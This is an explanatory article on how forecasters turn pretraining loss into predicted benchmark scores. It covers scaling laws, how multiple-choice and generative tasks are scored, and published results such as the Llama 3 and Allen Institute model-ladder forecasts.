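# From pretraining loss to benchmark scores: how much error this step adds to AI capability forecasts

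## What pretraining loss is and how forecasts use it

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of building the model, it processes a huge collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The loss at the end of this stage falls so regularly as developers use more computing power that they can often forecast it before training begins. But economists, governments and the developers themselves want to know what the finished model will be able to do, so a forecaster has to translate the loss into a score on some test of ability. Many researchers regard this translation as the least reliable step in the forecast.

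### Tokens, surprise and perplexity

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, a probability of coming next. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token's surprisal is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1. Surprisal is measured here in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, as the bit is for base-2 logarithms.

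Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.1 at the next, the surprises are 0.69 and 2.30 nats, and the loss is their average, 1.50 nats per token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 4.5, equivalent to spreading probability evenly over 4.5 tokens.

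Developers measure the loss on a validation set, which is text they hold out of training. The loss is measured per token, but developers split text into tokens differently, so comparing their losses requires another unit, such as bits per byte.

### The scaling law for loss

The formula that most forecasters use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with

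L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to the model's finite size, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to training on a finite amount of text. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Many sentences can continue in several ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. This loss remains "even with infinite model size and infinite data" (*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, 2026). The other two terms together make up the reducible loss.

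Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6 × N × D. In this work, the best split of a given compute budget between model size and training text was about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more text.

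The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published scatter plot and fitted the formula again, obtaining A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172. The original optimizer had stopped too early, and the printed exponents were rounded too much. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone increased the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

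The table below applies the formula to models with 20 tokens per parameter. The last column uses the 2022 constants without the rounding.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss, 2024 constants | Loss, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 3.16 billion | 63.2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 | 2.281 |
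| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 2.106 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 | 1.795 |

Ten times the compute lowers the first model's loss from 2.530 to 2.290 nats. This is only 9.5% of the total loss but a third of the reducible part, which falls from 0.713 to 0.473. The next tenfold increase removes another third of the remaining reducible loss, a smaller drop of 0.159 nats. By the bottom of the table, more compute barely lowers the loss.

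The last two columns also show how a loss forecast can go wrong. The two sets of constants describe largely the same experiments, and their predicted losses agree to within 0.001 nats at a billion parameters. At a trillion, the predictions differ by 0.083 nats, mostly because the constants imply different values of E. Small runs don't constrain E well because their reducible loss is still large. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

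### Why the average moves smoothly

Measured loss follows a smooth curve partly because it is an average over a validation set that can hold millions or billions of tokens, so the random variation from individual tokens cancels out. This explains why the measurement has little noise, but not why the underlying loss falls so smoothly. A model could have learned grammar one week and arithmetic the next, with a visible drop in loss each time.

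In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. At many checkpoints, they recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set, rather than only the average. The loss on a typical token did not fall smoothly but stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then settled on a lower plateau. When they repeated the training from different random starting points, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance in the training process.

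Tokens differ mainly in when their loss drops. Many drop early and progressively fewer drop later, and the distribution of these times follows a power law. When the researchers gave every token's drop the same shape and kept only its timing, they could still reconstruct the rate at which the average loss fell. The same held when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training time, across more than 110 runs with models of up to about 6 billion parameters. An intervention provides stronger evidence than this after-the-fact reconstruction. Giving more weight to documents whose tokens were about to drop in loss made validation loss fall 11% faster, though this test used a small model of 290 million parameters.

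On this account, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt changes spread over the course of training. Loss is predictable because it averages over all of them. A test of ability depends on only some of these changes, and when that selection is small, averaging does not make the score predictable in the same way.

### From compute to ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has exam-like multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, each with four options, so guessing gives 25%. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used it to compare two models trained with the same amount of compute: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and their own Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the training text. Chinchilla had a lower perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles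 (7.16 against 7.75) and a higher MMLU score (67.6% against 60.0%). They warned that the perplexity gap might be partly an artifact, since a larger training set is more likely to include the test articles. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

A forecast of what AI will be able to do therefore goes from compute to loss, then to benchmark score, and finally to real-world ability. A two-stage forecast goes as far as the benchmark score. The forecaster first trains a series of small models, fits the scaling law to their losses and extrapolates it to the planned model. A second curve, usually S-shaped and fitted to models whose loss and score are both known, then converts the predicted loss into a predicted score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*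 (2026) describes a growing line of work that uses this two-stage method. The alternative is a direct forecast, which predicts the score from compute without using loss.

Many two-stage forecasts replace general loss with task loss, the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers. The forecasts for Delphi, an open series of models from 2026, are an example. According to the Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation page for one of these models, the developers first extrapolate the probabilities that their models assign to the answers, then convert these to accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Using task loss moves some of the translation from general text to a particular test into the first stage, so any error in that part counts toward the first stage instead of the second.

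The two-stage forecast stops at the benchmark score, and inferring real-world ability from that score raises further problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice, because many tests are outdated, cover narrow tasks or have leaked into the training data. It also notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Both come after pretraining loss is measured, so a forecast based on that loss misses them unless the second curve accounts for them. Some forecasters skip benchmarks entirely. Convergence Analysis describes one such attempt, a 2023 report in which the research institute Epoch used scaling laws to estimate when AI would reach human-level performance, based on how hard a model's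 text is to distinguish from a person's.

### Measuring the errors

The absolute error of a forecast is the distance between the predicted and the true value, in percentage points for accuracy and in nats for loss. The relative error is that distance as a percentage of the true value. In 2021, using their judgment rather than a loss curve, 73 competitive human forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2022 would be 57.1%. Chinchilla had reached 67.6% by then, so the forecast was at least 10.5 percentage points too low, a relative error of at least 15.5%. The same absolute error is a larger relative error when the true value is smaller. A miss of 2 points is a relative error of 8% when the true score is 25%, but about 2.2% when it is 90%.

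Relative errors make loss forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible and hardly changes from one model to the next. The Delphi team registered its prediction for its largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and came within 0.2% of the final loss, which is a very good forecast. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the table, however, 0.2% of the loss is 0.004 nats, or 1.4% of the part that training can reduce.

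Not every loss forecast is this accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's own forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average. A plain fit of the Hoffmann formula to the same series of smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much, so the accuracy of the first step depends heavily on who makes the forecast and how. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tests the fitting procedure on four published series of models. It searches for other curves that match the known runs at least as well as the standard fit, and extends them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the series, the most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, which a better algorithm can fix, but on an artificial data set, two curves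 within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

Such factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curve is so flat at large scale. With the 2024 constants, ten times the compute in the table's bottom row would lower the loss by only 0.02 nats. Whether that matters depends on how much it changes the benchmark score.

This is also what makes the "weakest link" charge testable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, contrast well-established laws for pretraining loss with an inconclusive literature on predicting particular abilities. But nats and percentage points are different units, and one cannot say that an error of 0.02 of the first is smaller than an error of 4 of the second. Both have to be expressed as errors in the score. Let g be the fitted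 curve from loss to accuracy, L the true loss of the new model, L̂ its predicted loss and s its true score. Then

g(L̂) − s = [g(L̂) − g(L)] + [g(L) − s]

The first bracket is the error from predicting the wrong loss. The second is the error that would remain if the forecaster had known the loss exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that near the new model's loss the curve rises by 60 points for each nat the loss falls. A loss forecast that is 0.02 nats too low then makes the predicted score 1.2 points too high. If the curve is still off by 4 points when given the true loss, translating loss into a score adds much more error than forecasting the loss. Near chance level, where the curve is almost flat, even a poor loss forecast would barely change the predicted score, but where the curve is very steep, the first bracket could be larger than the second.

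The charge is true if the second bracket is typically larger in magnitude than the first for models that were not used to fit either curve. The test has to measure the two brackets separately before comparing them, because errors of opposite sign can cancel and make a forecast accurate even when both steps are inaccurate.

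## How a model's probabilities become a benchmark score

A forecaster who knew a model's loss exactly could still get its benchmark score wrong, partly because of how developers compute the score. On many multiple-choice tests, they use the same kind of token probabilities that they use to compute the loss. But the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answers does not measure.

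### Four steps from log-likelihood to accuracy

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, gives the example of a school science question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron. In one common method, the scoring program appends each option to the question separately and records the probability the model gives each of the option's tokens.

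The first step is the log-likelihood of an option. For option i with m tokens y₁ to yₘ after the question x, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* gives the usual formula, a sum over the tokens:

ln pᵢ = ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

For the correct option, this number with its sign reversed is the model's loss on that answer. It is less steady than pretraining loss because it covers only one answer to one question, while pretraining loss is averaged over millions of tokens.

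The second step turns the log-likelihood into a probability, and the third divides by the total for all listed options:

pᵢ = exp(ln pᵢ)

qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

The probability pᵢ is usually small because the model also assigns probability to the many possible continuations that are not on the list. The relative probability qᵢ excludes those continuations. The program then picks the option with the highest qᵢ and gives the model 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all questions.

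Longer options have more tokens, so they tend to have lower probabilities. To correct for this, many programs divide each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens or characters before ranking the options. Another correction subtracts the option's log-likelihood after the word "Answer:" alone, so that an option isn't penalized for unusual wording. Gu and colleagues tried these rules on 15 models and fixed one rule for each of ten benchmarks. The fixed rule typically scored within about a point of the best rule for a given model.

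### When a better loss gives a wrong answer

Suppose a developer scores two models on the question about the Earth's core, and the larger one has learned more geology.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of iron (correct) | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of magma | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Probability of basalt | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Probability of quartz | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Loss on the correct answer, in nats | 3.91 | 3.22 |
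| Relative probability of iron | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy on this question | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. But it also gives magma more than three times the probability, so it gets the question wrong. Someone who saw only the two losses would have predicted that it would get the question right.

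With four options, the model always answers correctly if the correct option's relative probability is above 0.5, and always answers wrongly if it is below 0.25. Between these values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. If the correct option has 0.4, for example, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each but wrong when one of them has 0.5.

### How much predictability each step removes

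Schaeffer and colleagues measured how these steps change the relationship between score and compute. They used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in each family. They did this first for the log-likelihood of the correct answer and again after every later step.

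On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting log-likelihoods into probabilities leaves rank correlations unchanged, because the models stay in the same order. When the researchers restricted the probabilities to the listed options, only about 40% were still above 0.75, and the share fell further when they measured accuracy instead.

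The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The researchers compared the metrics across benchmarks, model families and four ways of summarizing the correlations. They expected log-likelihood to be the most closely related to compute and accuracy the least. This ordering held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, and in at least 85.6% and 90.4% for the rank-based Spearman and Kendall correlations.

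Part of the final fall, from relative probability to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits its correlation with compute. The most regular pattern possible is for every model below some level of compute to get the question wrong and every model above it to get it right. Even then, the Spearman correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 only if the switch happens within the middle half of the models, ranked by compute. This limit can't explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because relative probability varies continuously, so that drop is better evidence that wrong options weaken the relationship.

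It also explains why a smoother metric does not solve the problem. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the relative probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

Brier score = (1 − q_correct)² + the sum of q² over the wrong options

Lower values of this metric are better. Researchers sometimes prefer it to accuracy because it has no threshold at which a score can suddenly jump. But it is calculated from the relative probabilities, which already depend on the wrong options, and on ARC-Challenge its correlations with compute were about as weak as those of the relative probabilities. In the example above, the metric worsens from 0.40 to 0.62 while the loss improves.

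Forecasters usually want the score on a whole benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel across a thousand questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer, so average accuracy is not a function of average probabilities. This is true, but some fluctuations can still cancel, because the benchmark score stays the same if one question flips from right to wrong and another flips the other way. The greater danger is a trend that many questions share, such as larger models giving more probability to plausible wrong answers.

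Some evidence suggests that a benchmark can have its own regular trend, different from the trend in loss. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies models that can look up documents before answering. The documents raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but they raised it relative to the wrong options most in large, heavily trained models. This reversal appeared on five of six benchmarks, as soon as the wrong options entered the calculation and before the program picked an answer. Even so, a formula fitted directly to the share of wrong answers had an average relative error of 6.30% in cross-validation, almost the same as the 6.29% for perplexity on the correct answers. These are percentages of different quantities, and cross-validation is easier than extrapolating to a much larger model. Still, the result is evidence that benchmark scores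 follow a pattern even though they depend on the wrong options.

### Can forecasters predict the wrong answers?

A forecast based on the loss on correct answers must therefore also predict how probable the wrong answers will be. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for wrong options "might be achievable". On several benchmarks, the probabilities of correct and wrong options rose together as compute increased. That makes sense if a model first learns which words belong to a subject and only later which of them answers the question.

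But among questions with the same probability for the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over the benchmark would not help much, because accuracy depends on the most probable wrong option in each question. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, and the researchers leave open whether anyone can fit such trends and extrapolate them reliably. They also did no backtesting, which would have meant holding out the largest models and predicting their results from the smaller ones.

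In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) fit a separate curve for each question, using a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted probability of the correct choice is σ(d · (θ − z)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and θ rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. After a one-time calibration on existing models, the method ranked models about as well as conventional fits or better, using only 50 questions per benchmark. However, it has no separate terms for the wrong options, so it cannot predict that a particular wrong answer will become more probable.

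The value of including the wrong options also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 different collections of text. They tested which measurements on the small models best predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model. For most small models, the plain probability of the correct answer did at least as well as any other metric. Metrics that penalize probability on wrong options tended to overtake it only when the small models used more than about a tenth of the billion-parameter model's training compute. The study tested predictions of rankings, which are easier to get right than scores, but it suggests that the probabilities a very small model gives to wrong options reveal little about those a large model will give.

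### Full answers or letters

The method described so far scores each option as a piece of text, which most researchers call the cloze format. The prompt leaves out the other options, so their order cannot affect the result, but "none of the above" makes little sense as an option. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both formats as common.

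The same model can get very different scores in the two formats. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 22 models and eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with full answers. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full answers. Questions such as "Which of the following…?" require comparing the options, whereas pretraining teaches models to continue text. Including up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

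Small models do badly when they have to answer with a letter, because they must work out the answer and then match it to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls this matching skill "symbol binding". Without it, a model's choice of letter has little to do with the question. In an extreme example from *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), GPT-2, a model from 2019, chose A almost every time. It was right on nearly all questions whose answer was A and wrong on nearly all others, so it scored near chance level regardless of what it knew about the subject.

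When Gu and colleagues tested 15 models on ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight scored near chance with answer letters but above chance with full answers. At the strong end of the range, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with full answers. Gu and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training. Its letter-format score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens (roughly 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs), then rose past its full-answer score, which levelled off.

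This complicates extrapolation from a model ladder. When models are scored on answer letters, the small ones may all sit at 25%, leaving no trend to fit, and the later rise partly reflects learning the format rather than the subject. When they are scored on full answers, the small models' results are useful, but they predict a score that nobody will report for the large model. OLMES reports the better of the two results for each model. This is fair for comparing finished models, but a curve through these scores switches from one measurement to the other partway along.

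### Written answers and code

Many tests of mathematics and programming have no options at all. The model writes a solution, and a program checks the final number or runs the code. Developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With random sampling, a model's chance of success per attempt, s, is the combined probability of every solution the checker would accept, so the model can succeed even if its most likely answer is wrong. If s is 5%, the model has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Nobody can list every acceptable solution, so researchers use the probability of one reference solution as a stand-in, though the model may solve the problem in a completely different way.

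Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how well such scores can be forecast, using the Pythia models and 128 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). One of their formulas predicts the pass rate from compute C:

−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

The three constants depend on k. Unlike the 2024 study of multiple choice, this one included a backtest, in which the researchers predicted the largest model's pass rate from models trained with less compute. On GSM8K, for one attempt or a hundred, the relative error settled at about 10% once the fit included models within a factor of 100 of the target's compute. This error is measured on the logarithm of the pass rate, so for a true pass rate of 2%, it would mean a forecast of about 1.4% or 3.0%.

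A formula based on the probability of the reference solutions was about as accurate overall. Its constants were much more stable on GSM8K, barely changing even when the researchers fitted them only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. It lost this advantage on MATH, where its exponent was stable over only a 100-fold range of compute, compared with a 1,000-fold range for the compute formula's exponent. All of these results come from a single family of fairly weak models.

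Even pass rates are of little use for the smallest models because almost all of them are zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, therefore evaluates small training runs by bits per byte on correct, often human-written, answers and uses the actual tests only for larger models. Magnusson and colleagues found that this kind of substitution works better for code than for mathematics. On two programming benchmarks, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer in the small models raised the share of correctly predicted winners from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, it made almost no difference. The small models' probabilities did predict more than 80% of the winners on those mathematics benchmarks when the billion-parameter models were also compared by probability, so the forecast failed in the step from probability to accuracy.

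## Fitting a curve from loss to accuracy

Forecasters rarely try to predict the probability of each wrong answer. If those probabilities change in a regular way as models improve, a curve fitted to measured losses and accuracies captures the effect on accuracy, so forecasters don't need to model it separately.

### Four parameters

The usual S-shaped curve is a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

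L is the loss, and b is the accuracy that the curve approaches at very high loss, normally chance level. The curve's height above b is a, so its top is at b + a. L₀ is the midpoint, the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and b + a, and k sets the steepness.

For example, on a four-option benchmark with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 0.9 bits per byte and k = 6, the curve gives an accuracy of 28.6% at a loss of 1.4, 62.5% at 0.9 and 89.4% at 0.6. It is steepest at the midpoint, where accuracy falls by a·k/4, or 112.5 percentage points, per unit of loss. A loss forecast that is 0.02 too high makes the predicted accuracy about 2.3 points too low at the midpoint, but only 0.4 points too low at a loss of 1.4. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a two-stage forecast on the Delphi models, where small errors in loss became large errors in accuracy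 near the steepest part of the curve.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) gives the standard reason for assuming an S shape. A model with a very high loss can only guess, and no model can score above the benchmark's maximum, however low its loss, so the curve has to be flat at both ends. But this argument doesn't determine the shape in between. A sigmoid levels off at the same rate at both ends, and a benchmark's curve need not. On a benchmark with many easy questions and a few very hard ones, accuracy would rise quickly as loss fell and then level off slowly.

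Tests have not shown that any one curve shape is clearly best. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolates one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to later points in its training. On ARC-Challenge, a sigmoid was typically off by 7 points and an exponential curve based on loss by 13. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, the exponential was off by only 0.1 points and the sigmoid by 3.6. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), compares a sigmoid with a straight line as the second stage of a forecast. Across its benchmarks, the average relative errors were almost equal, at 6.4% and 6.7%. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid fit the smaller models closely but extrapolated badly.

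### Llama 3 and ARC-Challenge

Meta used the method to forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, before training it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs and identified the best model size for each compute budget. It then fitted a straight line relating training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers on ARC-Challenge.

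For the second stage, the developers fitted a sigmoid from log-likelihood to accuracy. The small models alone could not show what happens at high accuracy, so they added models from the previous generation, Llama 2, which were trained with more compute. This filled in more of the curve, but it assumed that both generations lie on the same curve, even though Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer.

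The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small models. Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and said it was only slightly too low. But this was one model on one benchmark, so we can't tell from it how often the method fails.

### The Allen Institute's model ladder

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, reports a more demanding test, which forecast eight benchmarks separately. The ladder had 16 models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training text (1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount). The targets were two of the institute's OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion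 parameters trained on 5 trillion. A 2025 revision adds a third target, with 32 billion parameters.

Training all 16 ladder models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, just under 1% of the compute for the 7B and 13B targets combined. Predicting the targets required a large extrapolation in both compute and tokens per parameter. The 13B model used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The 7B and 13B models were trained on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 200 for the ladder models.

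The middle step was task loss, measured in bits per byte on the correct answers. The researchers predicted it from model size and training tokens using the Hoffmann formula, whose five constants they fitted separately for each benchmark. Each fit used only 16 data points, one from the end of each run.

For the sigmoid, the researchers had about 1,400 points because they could also use checkpoints, which lay on the same curve as finished models, whatever the model's size. They dropped the first tenth of each run, where the measurements were noisy, and averaged the rest over five neighboring checkpoints. They then chose the four parameters that minimized the squared differences between the curve and the measured accuracies. The curve is less well supported than the number of points makes it look, because neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model and all the checkpoints are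 much weaker than the target models.

The forecasts concern accuracy with full answers, because the S-curve breaks down when models this small have to answer with letters.

Both formulas fit the ladder models closely. On every benchmark, the average relative error was at most 1.2% for the loss formula and 2.6% for the sigmoid. The table shows the results for the targets. The third column gives the error that remained when the researchers put the 7B model's true loss into the sigmoid, converted here to percentage points. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

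| Benchmark | Predicted loss, 7B | Accuracy from true loss, 7B (points) | Predicted and true accuracy, 7B | Chained error, 7B (points) | Chained error, 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | within 3% | within 1.5 | 48.4%, 49.0% | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | within 3% | within 2.5 | 81.2%, 82.0% | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag | within 3% | within 2.5 | 82.5%, 81.3% | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| Social IQa | too high | +2.8 | 58.7%, 59.9% | −1.2 | −1.7 |
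| CommonsenseQA | too low | within 2.2 | 75.7%, 72.6% | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | within 3% | −4.1 | 44.2%, 49.4% | −5.2 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | too high | −3.8 | 76.6%, 84.6% | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | too high | −4.7 | 51.5%, 61.9% | −10.4 | −11.1 |

The chained forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The errors were about 2 points or less on the first four benchmarks, which include MMLU, HellaSwag, and tests of everyday physical and social reasoning. The curves had also fitted the ladder well on ARC-Challenge, but the errors there were more than 10 points, so a close fit to small models did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

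The relative error in the predicted loss averaged 5.2% for the 7B model. Since the errors on four benchmarks were within 3%, those on the other four must have averaged more than 7%. The 5.2% average is far worse than the best forecasts of general pretraining loss, such as Delphi's 0.2%. Loss on a few hundred or thousand short answers is evidently harder to extrapolate than loss on a large body of text.

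The forecast for Social IQa was close only because two errors offset each other. Given the true loss, the sigmoid predicted a score 2.8 points too high, but the predicted loss was also too high, which lowered the forecast by about 4 points. On the two ARC benchmarks, both errors lowered the forecast, so they added up.

The average of about 4 points also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two of the ten benchmarks they started with, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. On the other eight, forecasts tended to be worse where scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next.

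A score averaged over many benchmarks is easier to forecast. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies a similar method to CORE, which averages accuracy on 22 tasks after rescaling each so that guessing counts as zero. The researchers fitted a separate loss formula and sigmoid for each of 17 tasks, averaged the predicted scores and converted the result to the full CORE scale. They predicted a score of 0.3837 for a larger model left out of every fit, and it scored 0.3865. This error of 0.3 points is much smaller than any typical error in the table, but averaging lets forecasts that are too high for some tasks offset those that are too low for others.

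### Task loss or general loss

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with the loss on C4, a large collection of web text. Task loss gave better forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks they cared about most. But averaged over all eight benchmarks, C4 loss gave smaller errors, about 2.0 points for the 7B model and 3.5 for the 13B model, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 for task loss. General loss is easy to predict. Task loss is more closely related to the score, but the ladder shows how much error predicting it can add to the forecast.

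In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) based their method, FLP, on general loss. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on a validation set of code, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web text. For the second stage they used checkpoints, as the Allen Institute did, but kept only those that scored at least 5 points above chance. They fitted a straight line to these checkpoints instead of a sigmoid, which had predicted less accurately in early trials.

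A line can work because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, but it fails near the ends. A line along the steepest part of the example curve above would predict an accuracy of 107.5% at a loss of 0.5. FLP's targets were evidently not that close to the end of the curve, since its relative errors on six benchmarks, including trivia questions and programming problems, stayed within about 5% for a 7B model and 10% for a 13B model.

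When Chen and colleagues applied Llama 3's method to the same models, it failed to predict the scores. They attribute this to their sparser data, since Meta could add many Llama 2 checkpoints to its curve. With few points, a line may extrapolate better than a sigmoid even if its shape is wrong, because it has two parameters to estimate instead of four. FLP's targets used only about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest small model, compared with about 80 and 200 times for the Allen Institute's, so FLP's smaller worst-case errors don't prove that general loss is the better middle step.

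The choice of measure seems to matter less when every model is trained on the same data mixture. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture fixed and fitted sigmoids from several measures to accuracy, including task loss, general loss and the Brier score. Nearly all the fits explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the same data also followed a single curve from loss to accuracy on each task, but the curves were noisy and their shapes varied widely between tasks.

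Average loss can be a poor predictor of benchmark scores when the training mixture changes, because two models with the same average may have quite different abilities. More code, for example, can lower the loss on code while raising it on ordinary text. In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues varied the share of code in the training data from zero to half, measured the loss on each kind of text separately, and used a small neural network to predict scores from these losses. For most benchmarks, this brought the errors within 10%. On the trivia benchmark they were still 20% to 30%, because scores rose from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, a range in which the researchers had trained almost no models. With a fixed mixture, using separate losses made the forecasts worse, because the losses all fell together and gave the network no extra information.

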